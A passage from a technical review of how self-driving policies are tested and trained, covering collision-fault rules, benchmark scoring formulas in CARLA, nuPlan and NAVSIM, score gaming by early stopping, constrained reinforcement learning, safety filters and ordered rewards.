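Eniser and colleagues compare the tested policy with itself, so they don't need a second policy. Their method adapts *metamorphic testing*, in which a tester who doesn't know a program's correct output checks whether the program's outputs for related inputs are consistent.

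A state t is a *relaxation* of a state s if t is at least as easy to handle. More exactly, for every policy that starts from s, some policy that starts from t must succeed with every seed with which the first one succeeds. In one test game, a car drives through traffic on a two-lane highway. Removing some of the other vehicles gives a relaxation, because the car can make the same driving decisions and still avoid a crash. If the tested policy crashes more often in the lighter traffic, it has a bug in that state.

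Suppose that a policy crashes in 2% of runs with ten other vehicles, and in 5% after the tester removes one of them. Some policy can handle the nine vehicles with at most a 2% risk, so the 5% is higher than necessary. In symbols, the argument is

P\*(t) ≤ P\*(s) ≤ P(π, s) < P(π, t)

and the two ends of this chain are the definition of a bug in t.

The changes have to be small. Removing every vehicle would reveal little, because a policy that copes with heavy traffic will rarely fail on an empty road. Eniser and colleagues tried up to 500 single changes for each state they tested, and found thousands of bugs in well-trained policies for three simple games. *Gimitest* (2026) applied the method to Cart-Pole, where a smaller initial tilt of the pole makes the task easier, and found more than 100 cases in which the policy handled the larger tilt but failed with the smaller one. In *Failure-Based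 Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) conclude from Eniser and colleagues' work that testing only the hardest situations isn't enough, because an agent that passes those may still fail in easier ones.

The method does not detect avoidable failures if the policy fails equally often in both situations. It can also raise false alarms, because the proof is about exact probabilities, but the program estimates them from sample runs. With hundreds of comparisons per state, some differences will arise by chance.

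Someone also has to supply the relaxations, which are less obvious on a real road than in a game. If other drivers react to each other, removing a slow lorry may let a faster car reach the junction at the wrong moment. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* generates the comparisons automatically, but for classical planning problems, in which, unlike in traffic, every action has a known and certain result.

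### The at-fault rule in nuPlan

The driving benchmark nuPlan uses a simpler approach, based only on how the vehicles were moving when they touched. It tests *planners*, programs that choose a car's path, in scenes of up to 15 seconds taken from recordings of human drivers. The benchmark's documentation, *nuplan-devkit* (patk, 2023), sorts collisions into five groups and counts those that a properly working planner should have prevented as "at-fault".

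| Collision | At fault? |
|---|---|
| Something hits the tested car while it is stationary | No |
| The tested car hits something stationary | Yes |
| The front of the moving car hits a moving road user | Yes |
| A moving road user hits the moving car from behind | No |
| The moving car and a moving road user touch at the sides | Only if the car is not fully within one lane, for example during a lane change |

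Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, state the last case slightly differently and also blame the tested car for a side collision inside an intersection. They explain that the benchmark needs a rule for deciding fault because most of the other road users don't react to the tested car. In one mode, the simulator replays their recorded movements. If the planner brakes earlier than the human driver did, the replayed car behind continues at its recorded speed and hits the tested car. Penalising the planner for this collision would discourage it from braking.

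The rule is quick to apply and needs no second policy, but it produces both false positives and false negatives. The planner receives only the objects that were visible to the recording car, so a vehicle can suddenly appear right in front of the simulated car. The resulting crash counts as at fault, although no planner could have prevented it. When Dauner and colleagues replayed the human drivers' own paths, the paths scored 99 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, though the human drivers presumably hit nothing. Their planner scored 98, so such errors may account for a substantial part of its collision rate of about 2%.

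A few invented cases show how far the rule departs from avoidability. The car is in a faulty state in all four.

| Collision | Avoidable? | At fault under nuPlan's rule? |
|---|---|---|
| The car waits at a red light and another car hits it from behind | Probably not | No |
| The car stops in a fast lane for no reason and another car hits it from behind | Yes | No |
| A pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of the car, which is travelling at 20 m/s and has no room to swerve | Not from that moment on | Yes |
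| The car drives into a parked lorry visible from 100 metres away | Yes | Yes |

The car that stops in the fast lane is the most worrying of these cases. It causes an accident that another policy would easily have avoided, yet the rule doesn't count the accident as the policy's fault.

### Should unavoidable collisions count?

The argument for leaving out unavoidable collisions is that a fault count should measure the policy. A tester who places a pedestrian 5 metres in front of every car can make any policy fail every test. Such failures don't help a developer improve the policy, and counting them makes comparisons between policies depend on how many impossible situations each tester generated.

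One argument for counting unavoidable collisions as faults is that the pedestrian is hurt either way. Policies also differ in how severe these collisions are. In the braking example, a car that brakes at once hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s instead of 20 m/s, with 60% less kinetic energy. A tester who discards the collision as unavoidable won't distinguish this policy from one that doesn't brake at all.

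Counting unavoidable collisions as faults also favours defensive driving. If a tester excuses every collision that was unavoidable once the pedestrian had stepped out, a policy that passes parked vans at 20 m/s looks as safe as one that slows to 15 m/s, and it arrives sooner. The check by Kang and colleagues is less open to this objection, because the validation policy drives the whole test and can slow down before the pedestrian appears, provided the test starts early enough. But a policy can also be too cautious, like the robot that keeps stopping in a crowd, so a tester who counts every collision should also check that the car makes progress.

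The two positions conflict mainly when a tester reports a single number. A tester can avoid this by recording every violation and labelling it avoidable, unavoidable or undetermined. The "undetermined" label is needed because a collision isn't proven unavoidable just because the validation policy also failed to avoid it. A developer looking for something to repair can start with the collisions that another policy avoided, but someone estimating injuries needs to count every collision in tests that resemble real traffic.

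## Do driving benchmarks treat a collision as a fault or as lost points?

Researchers compare driving policies on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test drives with a fixed scoring formula. The formula usually produces a single number, so its designers have to decide how much a collision lowers the score. On the CARLA leaderboard, a collision takes away part of a drive's score. In nuPlan and NAVSIM, an at-fault collision usually reduces a drive's score to zero, but the benchmark then averages the scores of many drives. Bench2Drive publishes both kinds of score.

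### CARLA: a collision costs a share of the score

The CARLA simulator has a public leaderboard to which teams submit driving programs. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the score for a route as

driving score = R × P, where P = 1 / (1 + Σ c_j n_j)

R is the percentage of the route that the car completes, n_j is the number of infractions of type j, and c_j is a coefficient for that type. The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a static object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign.

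One collision with a vehicle reduces the score multiplier P to 1/1.7, so the car loses 41% of its points. Each further collision takes away fewer points. On a completed route, the second lowers the score from 58.8 to 41.7, and the tenth lowers it from 13.7 to 12.5.

A collision doesn't end the run, but the simulation can stop early for other reasons, such as the car straying more than 30 metres from its route or doing nothing for 180 seconds. The results file for each route lists the infractions by type, and the overall results give the number per kilometre. A tester can find the collisions there, but the leaderboard ranks teams by the driving score alone.

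### nuPlan and NAVSIM: a collision usually sets the drive to zero

NAVSIM uses recordings of real traffic. The policy plans the next four seconds, and a simulator carries out the plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. NAVSIM's *The Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS)* gives the formula of the original PDM score, or PDMS, as

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

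The terms are:

- NC, no at-fault collision: 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, ½ if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise
- DAC, drivable area compliance: 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise
- TTC, time to collision: 1 if the car never gets too close to a collision, and 0 otherwise
- EP, ego progress: a number from 0 to 1 for progress along the route
- C, comfort: 1 if acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits, and 0 otherwise

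*Driving on Registers* (2026) points out that a single failed multiplier gives a score of zero, whereas the terms in the weighted average can make up for one another. More progress can compensate for an uncomfortable ride, but not for running into a cyclist. NAVSIM calculates the terms after the full four seconds, so a collision doesn't end the simulation early.

NAVSIM's score derives from nuPlan's closed-loop score, which works the same way on longer scenes. nuPlan's score has two more multipliers, one for driving against traffic and one for failing to make progress.

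The extended score, EPDMS, adds multipliers for driving direction and traffic lights, and weighted terms for lane keeping and for consistency between successive plans. In its two-stage version, the policy also has to plan from several follow-up scenes. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) gives the final score as the score of the initial scene multiplied by a weighted average over the follow-ups. A collision with a road user in the initial scene therefore makes the final score zero, while one in a follow-up with a weight of 0.2 lowers it by at most a fifth.

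Multiplying by zero is less strict if the benchmark scores each time step separately. In HUGSIM, a simulator with a similar formula, a collision sets only the current step's score to zero, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026). HUGSIM then averages the step scores and multiplies the result by the share of the route completed. If a car touches another vehicle during one step in a hundred and drives on, it loses about 1% of its score.

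### One collision compared with one early stop

Suppose one car completes its route but causes a collision with another vehicle on the way. A second car hits nothing but stops halfway. Both drive perfectly otherwise. For NAVSIM, "halfway" means an EP of 0.5, and for HUGSIM, the contact lasts for 1% of the steps.

| Formula | Completes the route, one collision | Stops halfway, no collision | Higher score |
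|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA 2.0 (until 2025) | 60 | 50 | Collision |
| CARLA 2.1 | 58.8 | 50 | Collision |
| HUGSIM | 99 | 50 | Collision |
| NAVSIM (PDMS × 100) | 0 | 79 | No collision |
| Bench2Drive success rate | Failure | Failure | Neither |

Only NAVSIM ranks the drive without a collision above the drive with one, as the requirement "must not hit obstacles" implies. Under CARLA's current rule, the car that avoids a collision has to complete at least 59% of the route to match the car that hits a vehicle. If the second car hits a pedestrian instead, it scores 50, the same as a collision-free car that stops halfway.

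CARLA's approach can reasonably be defended. The car that stops halfway also fails, because it doesn't arrive and may block the road. CARLA's long routes each contain around 100 difficult situations. A policy with an independent 99% chance of handling each one without an infraction would complete only 37% of its routes without any. If every infraction set the score to zero, most policies would score close to zero and would be hard to rank. Zeros are more informative on short drives, such as NAVSIM's four seconds.

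Bench2Drive, which also uses CARLA, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation. It reports CARLA's driving score and a success rate. According to *DriveDPO* (2025), a drive succeeds only if the car reaches its destination in time without a traffic violation. A collision therefore lowers the driving score and also makes the drive count as a failure in the success rate.

A policy's driving score can be much higher than its success rate. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) reported a driving score of 84.2 and a success rate of 67.3% for their policy TransFuser++. They counted a route as a success only if it scored 100, so the failed routes averaged about 52 points. A reader who sees only the driving score could miss that almost a third of the routes failed. The success rate, however, doesn't distinguish a crash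 from a late arrival.

### Stopping early for a higher score

Until 2025, CARLA's formula let a team score higher by driving less. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplied the score by a fixed factor for every infraction, such as 0.6 for each collision with a vehicle. Five such collisions reduced the score of a completed route from 100 to 7.8 (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). Route completion grows steadily with distance, but the penalty factor shrinks exponentially as infractions accumulate, so at some point driving further lowers the score.

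Zimmerlin and colleagues calculated that point. Let x be the fraction of the route that the car completes, L the length of the route in kilometres, and I the factor by which infractions reduce the score per kilometre. The expected score is approximately

100 × x × I^(xL)

The expected driving score is highest if the car stops after −1/ln(I) kilometres, where I is the factor by which infractions multiply the score per kilometre, provided that the route is longer than that. TransFuser++ has an estimated I of 0.43, so its best stopping point is 1.18 km on routes of more than 10 km. Stopping would also have helped a much better policy, because on routes of this length it raises the score whenever I is below 0.907, which corresponds to one collision with a vehicle about every 5 km.

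The car's target speed is set to zero after 1.5 km. The table shows the results on the 20 official validation routes, averaged over three evaluations.

| TransFuser++ | Route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps driving | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops after 1.5 km | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

The same trained policy scored five times as high when it left out most of its task. A version not trained on the test town improved from 1.08 to 3.73. Zimmerlin and colleagues also noted that none of the good entries on the official leaderboard completed more than about 18% of their routes, and inferred that all stopped early in some way. That inference is weaker, because a car that got stuck would have the same completion figure.

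The operators came to the same view of the formula. In its announcement of version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025, CARLA Leaderboard wrote that participants had been looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their software. The new formula adds the penalties up before dividing. If infractions occur at a constant rate and would add up to k over the whole route, the expected score is roughly

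100x / (1 + kx)

which rises with x however large k is. Driving on therefore pays on average.

Stopping before a particular danger may still give a higher score. A car that has completed 90% of its route without an infraction has 90 points. If it continues and hits a vehicle at the last junction, it finishes with 58.8. A policy that could predict the collision would score higher by stopping, which would also meet the requirement. The new formula penalises frequent collisions less, so five collisions on a completed route now leave 22.2 points instead of 7.8. The operators advise against comparing scores from the two versions.

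### High averages in 2026 and the collisions behind them

NAVSIM gives zero points to a scene in which the policy causes a collision with another road user. But researchers compare policies by their average score over about 12,000 scenes, so points from other scenes can offset the zeros. Suppose one policy causes such a collision in 2% of scenes and averages 95 in the rest, while another does so in 1% and averages 93 in the rest. The first policy has twice as many collisions but scores higher, 93.1 to 92.1.

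Sun and colleagues compare several planners, including their own RefineDrive, and list each planner's average NC beside its PDMS. A collision with a static object lowers NC half as much as one with a road user, so an average of 98.7 means that between 1.3% and 2.6% of scenes had an at-fault collision. The last column below gives this range for six planners.

| Planner | PDMS | NC | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
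|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 2.2–4.4% |
| RefineDrive's starting policy | 87.7 | 98.6 | 1.4–2.8% |
| ReCogDrive | 90.8 | 97.9 | 2.1–4.2% |
| ELF-VLA | 91.0 | 98.9 | 1.1–2.2% |
| ReflectDrive | 91.1 | 97.7 | 2.3–4.6% |
| RefineDrive | 91.7 | 98.7 | 1.3–2.6% |

ReflectDrive's PDMS is 7.7 points higher than that of UniAD, an older system, but its NC is slightly lower. Its PDMS is also marginally higher than ELF-VLA's, although its NC falls short of 100 by twice as much as ELF-VLA's does. Most of the differences in PDMS come from progress and from staying on the road. Even RefineDrive caused collisions in at least 150 or so four-second scenes. These figures can't be used as accident rates, because the benchmark selects its scenes and the other road users don't react.

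*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher score from its own tests of released planners. TOAD, which searches for the plan with the best predicted score, reached 94.9, slightly above the recorded human drivers' 94.6. Extra progress also raises the score, so this isn't evidence that TOAD drives more safely than they did.

### When a human failure excuses the policy

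Under the extended score, a policy automatically passes any check that the recorded human driver also fails in the simulation. NAVSIM's documentation gives the example of a car that has to enter the oncoming lane briefly to get round an obstacle. A tester with a rule against using that lane would still record a faulty state, but the benchmark doesn't deduct anything.

The exemption depends on simulating the human's drive correctly. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which that simulation went badly wrong. They tested Ignore-All, a planner that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. With one documented software setup, it scored 79.6 on NAVSIM's full single-stage test, while the recorded human drives scored 74.0.

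The cause was a numerical error. The scoring program recalculates the speeds in each plan, and with certain versions of its mathematical software it could produce physically impossible values. In one example, the car started at −491 metres per second. Both the simulated cars and the simulated human drivers ended up kilometres off the road. Because the humans had failed the road and lane checks, the exemption turned nearly all of Ignore-All's failures on those checks into passes.

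It seldom turned a collision into a pass. Ignore-All failed the collision check in 4.9% of scenes, compared with 10.7% for the human drives, because a car kilometres from the road is also far from traffic.

When Wei and colleagues calculated the motion in a more stable way, the human drives scored 88.9 and Ignore-All 13.3. On a set of 450 scenes, the human drives also scored far higher when the unchanged scoring code ran with other software versions. Nobody had trained Ignore-All to exploit the error, so this was a fault in the test rather than gaming. Wei and colleagues can't tell whether the error affected published results, because research teams rarely report their software versions. Separately, NAVSIM's maintainers have corrected the exemption once, and *DriveFuture* (2026) labels scores from before and after that correction differently.

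### Training on the benchmark score

Since 2025, developers have used these scores to train policies as well as to test them. Many of these policies are vision-language-action models, which build on networks trained on images and text and output a path for the car. Developers first train these models to imitate human drivers, then improve them by reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD used PDMS as the reward in this second stage, while Qwen-Drive used similar terms with different weights and added a reward for staying close to the human's path.

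A collision then becomes part of the training objective again, and the formula implies a tolerance for risk. A car that stands still without a collision scores (5 + 2)/12, or 0.583, if progress was possible. A plan that scores 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it causes a collision has a higher average score than standing still if its collision risk is below 5/12, or 42% per scene. It scores higher on average than a cautious plan that makes 80% of the possible progress if its risk is below 8.3%. These cases are simplified, since a risky plan will often lose points for near misses too. But scoring a collision as zero doesn't give safety strict priority when the policy is uncertain about what will happen.

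A policy trained with a score as its reward can also neglect whatever the score leaves out. PDMS gives no weight to driving direction. Zhu and colleagues constructed 42 pairs of plans that were nearly identical, except that one plan in each pair drove against traffic for an average of 8.8 metres. The mean scores differed by 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. If direction had been a multiplier, as it is in the extended score, the difference would have been 0.8.

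After reinforcement learning, the smaller released version of ReCogDrive improved from 86.3 to 90.5 in PDMS, but its direction score fell from 98.0 to 96.7 and its lane-keeping score from 86.0 to 80.2. Its planned paths also became more jagged. The larger version changed in the same way, though less. Training on an incomplete score doesn't always damage what the score omits, however. NoRD's PDMS rose from 73.8 to 84.6 while its direction and lane keeping both improved, although it started from a much lower score and so had more room to improve everywhere.

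Some of the gains also depended on the simulator. Zhu and colleagues ran the policies on 288 difficult scenes, replanning every half second. In one version, a simulated controller steered the car along each plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, the simulator moved the car exactly as planned.

| Policy | With controller, before → after | Moved exactly as planned, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive (smaller) | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
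| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

With the controller, reinforcement learning reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27. Without it, the number rose from 26 to 111, possibly because the controller smooths out erratic plans before the benchmark scores them, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect. Real cars have controllers too, so the version without one isn't necessarily more realistic. The results show that a higher score after training can depend on how the simulator carries out the plans.

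The extended score reveals some of these problems because it includes direction and lane keeping. On its harder two-stage test, reinforcement learning changed the smaller ReCogDrive's result from 27.8 to 27.0, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. NoRD's result rose from 17.8 to 25.7. But developers can also train on the extended score, and it will have its own omissions.

The clearest case of deliberate gaming is early stopping on the CARLA leaderboard, a loophole found by people rather than policies. Some policies trained on PDMS measured worse on direction, lane keeping and smoothness. No comparable finding shows a policy that learned to collide for a higher score, and PDMS gives no points for hitting another road user. To detect such a change, testers would have to publish the number of collisions before and after training, separately from the score.

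## How can a policy be trained to keep a requirement that is separate from its reward?

When developers use a benchmark score as the reward, a collision is again just one of the things that affect the total. Other training methods handle the requirement separately. A developer can limit the average number of violations, block unsafe actions while the car is driving, or reward progress only if the drive was safe. Each method makes the policy less able to trade collisions for reward, but the policy can still reach a faulty state.

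### A limit on the average number of collisions

A *constrained Markov decision process* has a second signal, the cost, alongside the reward. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) gives the usual form. The policy should maximise its expected discounted reward, subject to

E[Σ g^t c_t] ≤ d

where c_t is the cost at step t, g is the discount factor and d is a limit that the developer chooses. For the collision requirement, the cost can be 1 at the step in which the car hits something and 0 at every other step. The reward then needs no term for collisions.

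Developers often solve this problem with the Lagrangian method. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it as a way of turning a constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The algorithm subtracts a penalty λ for each unit of cost and adjusts λ during training. In its simplest version, it repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes.
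2. Calculate the average cost per episode, C.
3. Improve the policy in the usual way, using the reward minus λ times the cost.
4. Change λ to λ + α(C − d), or to zero if that is negative. The step size α sets how fast λ changes.

Suppose the limit is 0.01 collisions per episode, λ is 100 and α is 500. If the car collides in 5% of the episodes in a batch, λ rises by 500 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 20. If it collides in only 0.4%, λ falls by 3. The developer sets the collision limit, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty to try to meet it. With a fixed penalty, the developer would find out how often the policy collides only after training.

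However, a limit of 0.01 permits a collision in one episode out of a hundred, and each of those episodes contains a faulty state. The algorithm also lowers the penalty whenever the policy has fewer collisions than the limit allows. If faster driving brings more reward, the policy will tend to collide about as often as the limit permits.

If the simulation continues after a contact, an average of 0.01 can also come from one episode with ten contacts and 999 with none. Discounting shrinks the cost of late collisions, as it does late penalties. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that collided at step 500 of every episode would have a cost of about 0.0066 and meet the limit. A developer who wants collisions in at most one episode in a hundred should leave the cost undiscounted.

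### Bounding the chance of a violation, or allowing none

A stricter version limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. If the first collision ends the episode, this is the same as limiting the expected number of collisions without discounting, because each episode has either 0 or 1 collisions. If the simulation continues after a collision, an episode with ten collisions counts the same as an episode with one, as it does under the definition of a functional fault.

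The limit can also apply to each step, but small risks then add up. With an independent 1% risk at each step, an episode of 100 steps has a 63% chance of a violation. To keep the risk for the whole episode at 1%, the limit for each step has to be about 0.01%.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a limit of zero. Since costs can't be negative, an expected cost of zero means that the policy almost surely never enters an unsafe state, which is what "must not hit obstacles" requires. Developers often have to set a positive limit according to how many violations the agent needs in order to learn, which varies greatly between tasks. The paper objects that the limit then mixes the definition of the problem with a setting of the algorithm.

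A limit of zero violations is hard to train with, even if it is a good way to state the requirement. *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning* notes that constrained methods often fail to reach zero violations, because the cost signal becomes sparse as violations become rare. If a policy collides once in 10,000 episodes, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains no collision about 90% of the time, which leaves the algorithm no example to learn from. Some collisions are also unavoidable. If the training traffic includes them, no policy can meet the limit, and the penalty weight λ keeps growing.

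One remedy is to give the agent earlier warning. Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, added a model that predicts future violations and tested it on recorded traffic from Waymo and nuPlan. Success rate and cost both improved significantly, with large effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.86 for success and 0.70 to 0.83 for cost. Effect sizes don't measure how many collisions remained.

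### Replacing an unsafe action before it happens

A policy trained under a cost limit can still choose an unsafe action when the car is on the road. A *shield*, or *safety filter*, checks each action before the machine carries it out. *Brain-SAD* (2026) distinguishes methods that use soft constraints from those that keep every action inside a safe region during execution.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, divide a safety filter into three parts:

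- a monitor, which calculates a safety margin for the current state and often for the proposed action
- a fallback policy, which supplies a safe action
- an intervention rule, which determines when the fallback takes over

Most filters use an on-off rule. If the margin is above a minimum, the machine carries out the learned policy's action, and otherwise it carries out the fallback's. Some filters instead choose the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed, which engineers call projection.

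A filter that checks only whether the next step brings a collision will act too late, because the car in the earlier braking example needs 25 metres to stop. To act in time, the filter needs a model of how the car brakes and steers, where the obstacles are and what other road users might do. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that model. On a wet road where the car can brake only half as hard, stopping takes 50 metres, and a filter that still uses a dry-road model starts braking 25 metres too late.

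In the *Simplex* design, engineers use the machine's equations of motion to calculate in advance a safe controller and a region of states in which that controller can always keep the machine safe. The learned policy runs the machine while it is well inside this region, and the safe controller takes over near the edge. This works well for a cart on a track, which has simple equations of motion, but traffic has no such equations.

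A simpler kind of filter is already in use for trucks. PlusAI (2026) describes a planner, trained partly by reinforcement learning, that proposes several paths. A separate layer called Guardrails then screens them for collisions before the truck commits to one. PlusAI is describing its own product and gives no collision figures.

Cao and colleagues compared their own method, AutoSafe, with others on four simulated control tasks, and counted violations while the agents learned. The table gives averages over five runs.

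| Method | Cart-Pole | Insulin dosing | Drone | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74 | 24 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian | 99 | 24 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Projection filter | 44 | 13 | 877 | 17,502 |
| On-off filter (Simplex) | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Lagrangian method had more violations than no protection in three of the four tasks. It has to learn about safety from violations, and Cao and colleagues note that it needs much more training to converge. That is a serious drawback for a robot that learns in the real world, but less so for a driving policy that can crash harmlessly in a simulator. The projection filter did worse than no protection on the four-legged robot, so adding a filter doesn't by itself make a machine safe. The developers of the winning method produced these results and ran the competing methods themselves.

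### What frequent interventions do to learning

The on-off filter prevented nearly all violations on the drone, but the drone hardly learned its task. It averaged 17.5 points with the filter, compared with 741 with AutoSafe.

Cao and colleagues trace this to the filter's effect on the learning signal. Many algorithms train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good they are. When the filter steps in, the machine carries out the fallback's action whatever the actor proposed. Slightly unsafe and very unsafe proposals then have the same result, so the critic can't distinguish them and the actor doesn't learn how to avoid the next intervention. The sudden switch between controllers also makes the critic's estimates less reliable.

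They tested this on Cart-Pole with a safe controller that always steered the cart back to the centre. The on-off filter caused little trouble when the task was also to hold the cart at the centre. When the target was 10 or 20 centimetres to one side, the task and the filter conflicted. The number of interventions fell at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. At the same time, the critic's error rose sharply and learning stalled.

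AutoSafe replaces the switch with a gradual transition. The machine carries out

(1 − w) × learned action + w × safe action

where the weight w rises from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the edge of the safe region. For a safety margin m, scaled so that it is 1 in clearly safe states and 0 at the edge, the weight is

w = (e^(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (e^p − 1)

A larger p delays the intervention, and the agent learns p along with the task. Halfway to the edge, w is about 0.38 if p is 1 and 0.08 if p is 5. Because the formula is smooth, the actor still gets a learning signal while the safe controller is partly in charge. The agent's random exploration is also multiplied by 1 − w, so the agent explores less as the danger grows.

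In the off-centre Cart-Pole tasks, agents with AutoSafe kept learning and relied less on the safe controller over time. Cao and colleagues also used AutoSafe to train a real cart in three runs.

This seems unlikely to carry over to driving. The machine can always carry out a mixture of two possible actions, but the mixture isn't always safe. If the learned policy steers left around a bollard and the safe controller steers right, the average goes straight into it. AutoSafe hands over completely to the safe controller at the edge of the safe region, so safety depends largely on whether that controller can still avoid the bollard by then. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a good model of the machine, and that moving obstacles may require a different filter.

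### Paying for progress only after safety

A developer who has no such model can still change the reward so that no amount of progress makes up for a violation. RefineDrive, the planner whose benchmark results appear above, uses a reward of this kind. Sun and colleagues call a planned path *hard-safe* if it causes no at-fault collision, stays on the drivable area and never gets too close to a collision. The reward is

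R = 2F + (1 − 0.5F) × S + 0.25 × F × P

F is 1 for a hard-safe path and 0 for any other. P is progress, from 0 to 1. S is a safety score, also from 0 to 1, which is higher for larger margins and for violations that happen later.

An unsafe path has F = 0, which leaves only S, so its reward is at most 1. A hard-safe path has a reward of 2 + 0.5S + 0.25P, which is at least 2, so it always scores higher than an unsafe path, however much progress the unsafe path makes. S still differs between a scrape and a head-on crash, so a policy that fails often can learn how to improve.

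Like the benchmark score, this ranking applies to paths whose outcome is known, so a policy that is uncertain of the outcome may still gain by taking a risk. Suppose that standing still earns 2.5 and that a bold plan earns 2.75 if it stays safe and between 0 and 1 if it doesn't. The bold plan then has the higher average as long as its risk of becoming unsafe is below about 9% to 14%. This limit is stricter than the 42% limit under the benchmark score in a similar choice.

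Sun and colleagues trained their policy in two stages. They first ran the starting policy on the training scenes and collected its failures. For each failure, a program searched a bank of human drives for a similar path that would have been safe in that scene, and the policy learned to produce that path. They then trained the policy by reinforcement learning with the layered reward. The table shows what each stage contributed to the NAVSIM scores, where NC again covers at-fault collisions and TTC covers near misses.

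| Training | NC | TTC | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 98.6 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Corrections only | 98.7 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Corrections, then PDMS as reward | 98.2 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Corrections, then layered reward | 98.7 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
| Layered reward without corrections | 97.8 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |

With PDMS as the reward, the policy made more progress but had more collisions. With the layered reward, it made the same progress without the extra collisions. Over about 12,000 scenes, the half-point difference in NC means at least 60 more scenes with a collision under PDMS. This is the most direct evidence here that an ordered reward helps.

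The last row is less encouraging. Without the corrections, the policy trained on the layered reward had more collisions than the starting policy, although every collision put it in the lower band of rewards. Even the full method only kept NC at the level reached with the corrections. The improvement in safety came from the score for staying on the road, which rose from 96.4 to 98.2. Ordering the rewards this way therefore doesn't prevent a policy from learning habits that violate the requirement more often.

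An ordered reward also covers only the requirements on its list. RefineDrive's list leaves out driving direction and lane keeping, and RefineDrive ranked second to last among seven planners on both in the extended benchmark. Sun and colleagues give no scores on that benchmark from before the training, so the training may not have caused the low rankings.

### Driving policies trained on hundreds of millions of steps

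Two of the strongest results in simulated driving come from policies trained without a constraint, a shield or an ordered reward. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, pay a policy for one thing, the share of the route that it completes:

reward = progress in this step × soft penalties − T

The soft penalties are factors between 0 and 1 that shrink the progress the car earns while it commits lesser violations such as speeding. A collision ends the episode, and T deducts one more point. A full route is worth 100 points, so a car that collides in the first metres loses about 100 points, while one that collides with 2% of the route left loses only 3. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that an untrained car doesn't learn that not driving is better.

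Jaeger and colleagues compared this simpler reward with that of an earlier planner, Roach, whose reward adds up terms for speed, position and direction. Cars trained on Roach's reward sometimes waited at green lights, because they could easily collect reward by standing still at the next red light. When the algorithm learned from larger batches of experience, the driving score fell from 34 to 2 with Roach's reward but rose from 21 to 38 with the simpler one. Because the simpler reward worked with larger batches, they could train on 300 million steps, 30 times as many as earlier work.

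On a set of difficult CARLA routes, the resulting policy had 85% fewer collisions with vehicles than Roach (a rate of 0.36 instead of 2.42), and its rate of collisions with pedestrians was 0.01 instead of 0.45. A planner with hand-written rules had half as many vehicle collisions as the new policy, but it drove more slowly and received information from the simulator about which dangerous situation was coming. On nuPlan, CaRL scored 97.4 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, slightly below the best rule-based planner's 98.1. All these policies received the exact positions of other road users, so the results don't include errors from cameras and other sensors.

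In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy by *self-play*, in which an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself. Every car, cyclist and pedestrian in their simulator, GIGAFLOW, follows the same network, which learns from all of their experience at once. Together they covered 1.6 billion kilometres in one training run.

The reward in GIGAFLOW is a weighted sum of terms for collisions, reaching the goal, keeping to the lane and stopping at red lights. The simulator draws the weights at random for each agent and gives them to the network as an input. Some agents therefore drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. A developer can later choose weights that produce cautious driving, without further training.

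Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested this policy on other benchmarks without training on them, and examined every collision in two of them.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Collisions | What caused them |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 1,118 | 15 (1.3%) | Faulty starting positions or sensor noise (9), pedestrians who didn't react (4), others running a red light (2) |
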